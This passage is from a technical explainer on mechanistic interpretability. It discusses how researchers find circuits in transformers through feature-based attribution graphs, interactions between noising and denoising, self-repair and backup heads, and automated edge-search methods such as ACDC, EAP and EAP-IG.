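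Mueller's case study examines a circuit that was incomplete for this reason. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into it. Their search kept only components with a large enough effect on the final prediction, so the circuit did not show how the model built the feature.

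Mueller repeated the search with the activation of this feature as the metric, and several earlier features now appeared. Some in the first layer detect particular numbers and feed features that detect lists of numbers in any order, which feed features that detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features that detect commas and narrows to ones that detect commas within lists of numbers. The search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the many citations in that dataset rather than how the model counts.

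This is a single case with labels that Mueller assigned by hand, and the new metric doesn't show that the earlier features affect the prediction of "4". The case does show a trade-off, because requiring every component to affect the output hides the steps that build intermediate results, but keeping every local influence makes the graph too large to read. Mueller recommends keeping some local influences and using more varied data to filter out the accidental ones. An edge should then be read as a claim only about the two components it joins, unless someone has measured the whole path.

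### Features that can be exactly zero

Some researchers have tried to restore a clear difference between on and off by using the features learned by a sparse autoencoder as the units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a combination of these features, most of which are exactly zero on any given input. Zero ablation has a clear meaning for such features because zero is their resting value. Mueller's case study used features of this kind.

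Rewriting activations as features leaves out a part that can matter a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits of such features that include the missing part as an "error" node. The circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply the idea to the MLP layers. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, which reads the MLP's input and predicts its output through sparse features. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method also freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors at their values for the given prompt, so the computation between features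 involves only addition and multiplication by constants. As in the ReLU network, the result is an exact sum over paths, and a path through features contributes only if every feature on it is active.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting model matches the original only on the prompt in question, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. Researchers also prune the graph to make it readable. That study considered at most the 7,500 most influential features and notes that removing weak nodes and edges often helps with display. Gao and colleagues also point out that the original method does not fully explain why the heads attend where they do. A patch that changes attention, or switches on a feature that was off, can therefore have effects that the graph does not predict.

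Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the equivalent share for whole paths from the prompt to the output. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score can be lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 5% of the input at each step came from errors, only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the influence through a four-step chain would be free of them.

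A close match at each layer also doesn't guarantee that the whole model behaves the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with simpler replacements that use a subset of the original neurons. The transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs about as well as some of these replacements, but changed the full model's predictions more than any of them did.

### Networks with few connections

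Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also limited the share of activations that could be non-zero to about a quarter at each point, and used a form of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so zero activations stay at zero. A connection whose weight is zero is absent on every input, so nobody has to choose a threshold for removing it.

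Researchers tested weight-sparse transformers on 20 simple Python coding tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it while every other node was held at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quote has opened, and another records which kind. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Across the tasks, deleting the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the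 non-zero weights in these models can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

But the strength of a signal still matters. One circuit determines whether a model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. A head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and writes the result to one channel of the residual stream. The size of this number represents how deeply the lists are nested, and a later head responds only if it is large enough. The path carries a signal for both simple and nested lists, so we can't predict the model's answer just from knowing that the path is active. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close one bracket too few in a very long nested list, because the average becomes diluted. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

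They also tested whether on and off are enough by restricting every node in a circuit to two values. This often worked, although the results were noisy. Some nodes were hard to reduce to two values, including one with three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Allowing more non-zero weights made the nodes easier to reduce but made the circuits larger.

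Gao and colleagues also estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to reach frontier models. Removing weights after training takes less computation but does not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the circuits of pruned image models were generally slightly larger than those of the original models.

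A small circuit that reproduces a model's prediction may not be the only active route to it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined 16 prompts in a sparse language model and found that circuits of 20 neurons almost always reproduced the model's confidence in the next word. Removing the circuit cut that word's probability to a median of 12% of its original value. For some prompts, though, much of the probability remained, which indicates that other pathways support the same word.

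## Why does a path's effect depend on what the other paths carry?

In the two-layer example, sending the new input of 3 along one path at a time gave effects that added up to 10, although the total effect was 11. A researcher can also start with the new input on every path and switch one path at a time back to the old input. The output then falls by 4, 2, 4 and 2, which adds up to 12.

The paths' effects depend on each other because f1 outputs 0 until its input exceeds 4, and then outputs the excess. On the old input, f1 receives 3, so the first unit of any increase has no effect. The path through f0 adds 4 to f1's input and raises its output by 3. The path that skips f0 adds 2 and raises the output by 1. Together they add 6, of which only the first unit has no effect, so the output rises by 5, one more than the sum of the separate increases. In the other direction, f1 starts with an input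 of 9, and switching back either path alone leaves its input above 4. Its output therefore falls by the full 4 or 2, but switching back both paths lowers it by only 5.

### The interaction term

The same arithmetic applies to any component of a transformer and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the later layers without going through that component. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the network runs on a but component M has the value it takes on a′. In this notation, the effects that denoising and noising M measure are

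PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Both are effects of changing M alone, but the bypass carries the corrupted input in the first and the clean input in the second. Subtracting the PIE from the NIE gives the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every noising score therefore includes an interaction term, even if no one has measured it.

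In the example, let the clean input be 3, the corrupted input be 1, and M be the signal from f0 to f1. Only f1 is nonlinear, so the interaction depends only on its output. That output is 5 when both of its inputs are clean, 3 when only the signal from f0 is clean, 1 when only x is clean, and 0 when neither is. The interaction is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1.

Patching f0 as a whole, which also changes what it sends straight to the output, gives a PIE of 7 and an NIE of 8. Changing everything except f0 gives the pure direct effect (PDE), which is 3. The total effect is then

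TE = PIE + PDE + INT = 7 + 3 + 1 = 11

The last unit of the effect appears only when f0 and its bypass change together. f0's measured effect includes this unit under noising but not under denoising, and nothing in the network makes one choice more correct than the other.

### When the interaction is large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction. Let δM be the change in M's output between the two inputs, δB the change in the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream just after M into the logit difference. If Ψ is smooth, as it is in most transformers, then

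INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

∇²Ψ, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, measures how sharply Ψ curves. H̄ is the average of this matrix over all partial mixtures of the two changes, and the maximum is over the same mixtures. Second derivatives appear because the PIE and NIE measure the effect of moving M at two different settings of the bypass, so their difference is how much that effect changes as the bypass moves.

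The interaction can therefore be large only if the component M and the rest of the stream both change a lot and the later layers are nonlinear over the range of those changes. It is zero if M or its bypass doesn't change, or if their effects add, as they do in a linear network. In the earlier smoking example, by contrast, heart disease equals the amount smoked times blood pressure. Raising only one factor from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0, so the PIE and PDE are both 0 and the whole effect of 1 is interaction.

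The bound suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are very similar. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each measure and compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
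| Mary and John | The names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year becomes 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year becomes 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

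The clearest evidence is the pair of Mary and John results in GPT-2 small, because only the corruption changed between them, while the tasks differ in more than the similarity of their prompts. The correlation fell from 0.919 to 0.509. In a further test, the researchers moved a head's patched value gradually from clean to corrupted, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the value had moved.

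Some benchmarks contain almost no interaction. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance and can check whether a search method finds it. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only when one operation combines M's output with another value that the corruption changes, for instance by comparing two counts. Good results on these programs hardly show whether a method can handle the interactions in real models.

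### What noising and denoising miss

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 Mary and John sentences, each paired with a sentence that has three unrelated names. These are some of the heads in the known circuit, with their ranks among the 144 in brackets:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
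| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4th) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20th) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62nd) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7th) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect when it alone carries the clean signal. Removing it from a clean run changes little, because the interaction cancels nearly nine tenths of that effect. Head 9.6 is a more extreme case, because it copies the right name to the output but ranks among the three most harmful heads in the model under noising. Four of the backup heads behave like name movers, and noising lowers their ranks from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th.

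Noising ranks all nine of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads earlier in the circuit among the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. Restoring one of these heads in a sentence with three different names does almost nothing, because the other heads that would use its signal are still processing a sentence with no repeated name. A researcher who used only one of the two measures would therefore find either the heads that write the answer or the heads that work out which name to write, and would miss some of the other group.

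The PIE also varied a lot between sentences, by more than its average size for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

The sign of a head's interaction is evidence about its role but doesn't establish it. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, and both depend on the S-inhibition heads. Removing head 8.6 makes the induction heads less useful and halves the harm that the negative name movers do. These two changes move the logit difference in opposite directions, so patching the heads in pairs can distinguish them when their individual scores can't.

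### Ablating heads in groups

Patching several heads together adds interactions among the heads themselves. For a set of heads C,

effect of noising C = sum of the NIEs + sum of the cross-interactions

with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more heads in C. For two heads, it is the change in one head's NIE once the other has gone.

Cross-interactions can make a larger ablation do less damage than a smaller one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The gap comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Noising them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they push the output towards the correct name while the circuit is intact. Noising them when the circuit is already noised raises the logit difference by 1.08, so by then they push it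 towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the total of 3.68, apart from rounding.

This dependence matters for faithfulness, because the test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, and adding up the ablated heads' individual scores can't predict the result.

Cross-interactions can also make components look less important than they are. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing the output of its second MLP layer with an average lowered the score for later years by 0.374, and replacing the third's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates the importance of both.

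### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it, or when there are more causes than it needs. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term usually covers causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. Mueller warns that experiments that change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

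The NIE, PIE and interaction can all be 0 for every component, even when the components together determine the output. In the earlier majority vote among five components, suppose all five vote yes on the clean input and no on the corrupted one, and a yes majority scores 1. Noising one voter still leaves a yes majority, so every NIE is 0. Denoising one voter gives only one yes vote, so every PIE is 0. Each voter's interaction is the difference between its NIE and PIE, so it is also 0.

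The whole effect lies in the cross-interactions. Noising any three voters flips the result, so each of the ten groups of three has a cross-interaction of 1. Noising four also changes the output by 1, but each group of four contains four groups of three, so its cross-interaction must be 1 − 4 = −3. The cross-interaction for all five is 1 − (10 × 1) − (5 × −3) = 6. The terms add up correctly to 10 − 15 + 6 = 1, but it's hard to say what a cross-interaction of 6 means for a simple vote.

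*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining noising and denoising, because each finds components that the other misses. This would help with many simple circuits, but both methods fail on the vote because no single voter is necessary or sufficient. A zero interaction therefore shows only that noising and denoising give the same result for one component, and that result can be wrong.

### Self-repair

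In the vote, all five causes are active at once. In another kind of redundancy, called preemption, one cause acts and another would have acted in its place, as with the trainee assassin and the supervisor. Something similar, called self-repair, happens when researchers ablate part of a language model and later components change their output in a way that compensates for the loss.

Wang and colleagues, who first saw self-repair in the backup name movers, suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the resulting drop in the predicted word's logit with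 the layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to that logit. Removing a layer should lower the logit by at least the direct effect, because the removal may also disrupt later layers, but the drop was usually smaller.

After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less without the attention layer that promoted the word. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

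Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also looked for self-repair, ablating single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, and sometimes the model even did better without the head. The size of the effect varied so much from one word to the next that they doubted it had a single cause.

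Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation rather than other components. Ablating a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. By a rough measure, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend freezing the normalisation during ablations and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length most. They also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the ablated head.

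It is unclear why training would make a model compensate for ablated components, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that successive layers refine a prediction, so a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. In support of this, the backup heads started copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have such backups.

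### Is a backup really dormant?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "backup" components are already active in the normal model, where they counteract the signal that the researcher later removes, rather than waiting for something to fail. On this account, ablation only lifts their opposition to the signal.

A full ablation can't distinguish these accounts, because it tests only one level of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the level instead. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers set these core neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much some other unit r contributed to the right verdict. A dormant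 backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the Mary and John task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

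On this account, self-repair is a cross-interaction that grows steadily with the size of the patch. This may also explain why self-repair looked so noisy, because with zero, mean and resample ablation the patch size varies from prompt to prompt and the researcher doesn't choose it. But the evidence comes mostly from one task, and from units chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The linear relationship also held only between the two natural values of the signal. Counterweights therefore seem to be common, but it is too early to say that they explain all self-repair.

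The results in GPT-2 small are mixed. Negative name mover 10.7 normally hurts performance on the task, since noising it raises the logit difference by 1.25. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, noising 10.7 instead lowered the logit difference by 0.27. Much of the repair on this task may therefore come from 10.7 no longer lowering the logit difference. Backup head 10.2 also became more useful, with its NIE rising from 0.05 to 0.31. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect with and without the name movers, so they are more like extra name movers than replacements.

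### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backup heads by ablating each head twice, first in the normal model and then after removing a chosen set of primary heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In their version of the Mary and John experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

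Their ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. To check whether any similar damage would produce this result, they removed other sets of three heads that hurt the model about as much. The rate fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also disabled the name movers while keeping the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not respond. Holding those heads fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90.

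The growth in a head's effect equals the sum of the cross-interactions, of every order, that link it to the primary set. Computing this sum takes only two ablation runs per head, plus two that all the heads share. But the researcher has to know the primary set in advance, and the sum does not show which members of the set matter. The method also worked less well where nobody had mapped the backups. Across 12 tests of other head groups and prompts, its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

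### Searching over sets of heads

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to account for interactions without a known primary set. They use the same idea as Hitchcock's test of the two assassins, in which the supervisor was held fixed. The theory of actual causation calls a variable held fixed in this way a witness. In a network, the witnesses are later components that the researcher keeps at their normal values so that they can't compensate. On the Mary and John task, ordinary noising gave the backup heads a larger effect than the name movers, 0.74 against 0.14, but with witnesses the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

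Researchers rarely know which witnesses to hold, and they can't try every set of heads. The search program, JuntaLearner, therefore learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head a score of zero.
2. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to the scores and taking the k highest.
3. Noise each set on matched prompts, with or without witnesses, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
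4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the fall larger.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, k goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients they received over the whole run, with limits so that no single step dominates.

The program patches large sets of heads first because patching reveals the importance of two redundant heads only when it includes both. It then patches smaller sets to help separate the heads that matter from those that were just in the same large sets.

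*Slaying the Hydra* tests the rankings on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the researcher noises the circuit. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. The scores below are averages weighted towards small circuits, and higher is better. Matryoshka Attribution is a rival program that learns by patching everything outside the circuit.

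| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient approximation of noising | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, the program barely improves on noising one head at a time, which ignores interactions. The tuned version does better, but the researchers chose its settings using the same scores shown in the table, which probably inflates its results. Witnesses also helped less than the example suggests. Holding all the eligible ones lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, and improved only the net score in Qwen3-1.7B. None of the standard settings uses witnesses. Starting with large sets did help in all three models.

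JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on large models. Ordinary noising tests one head at a time, so it takes a run for every head on every prompt, while the computation JuntaLearner needs does not depend on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for ordinary noising. On the two smaller models, it was slower than ordinary noising.

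### Remove the interactions or report them?

Researchers who want a single number for each component can try to remove or reduce the interaction, but each method has a drawback. Using very similar prompts keeps the interaction small but hides parts of the circuit, such as the induction heads that noising ranks low when the names only swap places. Denoising excludes the interaction by definition but misses the early heads. Holding witnesses fixed stops later components from compensating, but the result describes a network that can't respond as the real one does.

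Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to report the interaction as a finding, following Ikram and VanderWeele's advice in medicine. In one of their medical examples, drinking alcohol was associated with more stomach infections among younger people and fewer among older people. An average over all ages would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful result. Similarly, a head with a large PIE and a small NIE probably has other heads that compensate for it, and a head with a small PIE and a large NIE probably depends on other heads.

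These readings were easy to check in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups by hand. Where many components share a function, an interaction score would mix several relationships, and there would be no labels to check it against. But reporting both measures takes only one extra patched run per component, and a large gap between them is a useful sign that a ranking depends on the rest of the network.

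Researchers cannot measure every interaction. The 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit have about 67 million subsets of two or more, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Counting subsets of paths instead of heads would give far larger numbers. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test, and they usually choose groups whose members they already suspect do the same job or depend on one another.

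## How can a program search for the paths that matter?

A program can take over some of the work of choosing what to test, but it needs a list of candidates short enough to get through. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each (query, key and value). Each of these 36 inputs reads the starting vector and the output of every component in the earlier layers. For layer i, counting from zero, that makes 13i + 1 sources. The layer's MLP reads the same sources and also its own layer's 12 heads, and the logits read all 157 outputs. The number of edges is therefore

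Σᵢ [36(13i + 1) + (13i + 13)] + 157 = 32,491

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) gives this formula for any number of layers and heads. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has 3.4 times as many components as GPT-2 small and 11.9 times as many edges (386,713).

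The number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges. A thirteenth layer would add 5,834 edges to GPT-2 small, an increase of 18%, but would multiply the model's 95 quadrillion paths by 26. Most search programs therefore work with edges.

### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the way researchers trace circuits by hand. Their program, ACDC, works backwards from the output:

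1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start with the whole graph and take the components in order, from the last to the first.
3. For each edge into the current component, replace the signal on that edge with its corrupted value, while keeping all earlier removals in place.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced model's output. If it rises by less than a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

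Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output, so the program removes its incoming edges too.

Because the removals accumulate, ACDC can handle some of the redundancy that makes one-at-a-time patching fail. In the majority vote among five components, it would remove the first two voters it tested and keep the other three, since removing any of those would flip the result. But which three it kept would depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one case.

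ACDC's clearest success was with GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing a later year. It kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand. Those edges covered all five types of component in the circuit.

The program did less well on other tasks. On the Mary and John task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because removing a component that hurts performance doesn't lower the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two small Tracr programs, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know which setting to trust.

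### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly.

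Suppose component u sends its output to component v. Patching this edge changes v's input by

δ = u(corrupted) − u(clean)

If x is the input that v normally receives and L is the metric, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

The estimated effect of the edge is therefore δ · ∇L(x), the change in the signal multiplied by the gradient where the signal arrives. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every edge, and one backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient. The program then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps as many from the top of the list as the researcher wants.

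The expansion leaves out the curvature of L, so it works best when δ is small or the later layers respond almost linearly. Syed and colleagues tested the estimates against exact patching in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. When they gradually applied the patch to the edge with the largest error, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

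However, a search needs a good ranking of edges more than accurate values. EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC afterwards on the edges EAP had kept improved the result on the documentation task, which suggests using EAP, the faster method, to discard most edges and the slower ACDC to check the rest.

### When the gradient is zero

EAP fails badly when the clean run is on a flat part of the function. Suppose two heads each write 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is the sum of what they write, up to a ceiling of 5:

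y = min(5, a + b)

On the clean prompt the sum is 8, well above the ceiling, so a small change in either head has no effect on y. The gradient is therefore zero, and EAP scores both heads as zero. But patching one head lowers y from 5 to 4, and patching both lowers it to 0.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this with integrated gradients. Its method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' embeddings in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. In the example, a blend that is a fraction t clean gives a sum of 8t. The gradient is 1 until 8t reaches 5, at t = 0.625, and 0 after that. It therefore averages 0.625, and each head scores −4 × 0.625 = −2.5.

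| Method | First head | Second head | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, exact average | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| EAP-IG, five blends | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |

Five blends, the number that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* recommends, come close to the exact average here. The method can also use KL divergence as the metric. EAP can't, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every gradient there is zero.

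EAP-IG blends the prompts, which changes both heads together, so it divides their joint effect between them. In the example, it gives the edge a score of −2.5, whereas patching that edge while the rest of the network stays clean has an effect of −1. This may be an advantage in a search for a circuit, which has to find edges that matter together. Another variant interpolates the activations instead of the prompts, but it needs more passes because their number also grows with the number of layers.

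Neither EAP nor EAP-IG shows how much of a score comes from interactions, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) modifies the backward pass to account for them.

### Learning which edges to keep

A program can also treat the choice of edges as a training problem. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a number m between 0 and 1, called a mask. The edge then carries a mixture:

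signal = m × (current value) + (1 − m) × (corrupted value)

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, describe the usual objective, which rewards masks that preserve the model's behaviour and penalises the number of edges they keep:

loss = KL(full model, masked model) + λ × Σm

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Because it adjusts all the masks together, it can detect that two edges are redundant or that one is useless without the other.

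This approach can require a lot of computation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used 32 H100 graphics processors to apply it to CodeLlama-13B. EAP is faster when the dataset is small, but Edge Pruning can make use of large datasets. Even the very sparse circuits that Edge Pruning finds in large models can have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard for a person to interpret.

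Learning a mask also risks creating a solution that the original model did not use. Wei and colleagues tested this with DiscoGP, a method that learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. They applied it to HuBERT, a speech model, on the task of identifying which of 15 vowels a speaker had pronounced. The full model with a trained classifier on top reached 79.8% accuracy on new recordings. The circuit DiscoGP found, which kept 3.3% of the edges and 7.6% of the weights, reached 89.2%. But a circuit it found in a randomly initialised network also reached 77.3%, far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing.

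Wei and colleagues take the gap between 89.2% and 77.3% as evidence that the circuit uses what the model learned in training. That seems right, but the search could reach most of the accuracy without any such learning. The circuit also outperformed the full model, so it can't faithfully describe how that model identifies vowels. DiscoGP's weight masks give it more freedom than a method that only removes edges. However, Conmy and colleagues also found that an earlier mask-learning method could sometimes fit networks whose trained weights they had reset. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control for any method of this kind.

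### Removing heads before patching

Accelerated Path Patching, which *APP* introduces, keeps the exact measurements and reduces the number of heads to test. It starts with FLAP, a pruning method that researchers designed to make models smaller. FLAP scores heads from their weights and activations, which takes only a few forward passes. But a head with large activations may do the same thing on every prompt, while a head that matters for one task can look unimportant. *APP* therefore adds a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of each weight by how much its input differs between the clean and corrupted prompts:

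score = |W| × ‖X(clean) − X(corrupted)‖

This favours heads that respond to the difference between the prompts. Some circuits also need heads that behave the same way on both, so the program combines the two methods:

1. Prune with ordinary FLAP, stopping just before performance drops sharply.
2. Do the same with the contrastive version.
3. Keep every head that survived either round.
4. Run automatic path patching on those heads only.

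Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average. Across five tasks and four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the whole procedure took 60% to 93% less time than path patching on the full model and used 2.5 to 15 times less computation.

The faster version's circuits were somewhat worse, restoring 70% of the logit difference on average, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, path patching selected 21 heads, which restored 97%. The faster version selected 19 heads, including 18 of the same ones, and restored 82%. The gap was larger in GPT-2 large, where the faster version found 92 of the 193 heads that path patching selected and restored 68% instead of 93%. Path patching can't recover a head that pruning has already removed.

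### A circuit for a single prompt

The methods described so far usually average over many prompts that test the same ability, but a user may want to know why a model gave a particular answer to one question. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits for single prompts and found that EAP-IG did much worse on them than on whole datasets. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a circuit based on the whole Mary and John dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits based on one sentence recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute the gap to noise in the gradients, which averaging over a dataset reduces, and to EAP-IG ignoring interactions between edges.

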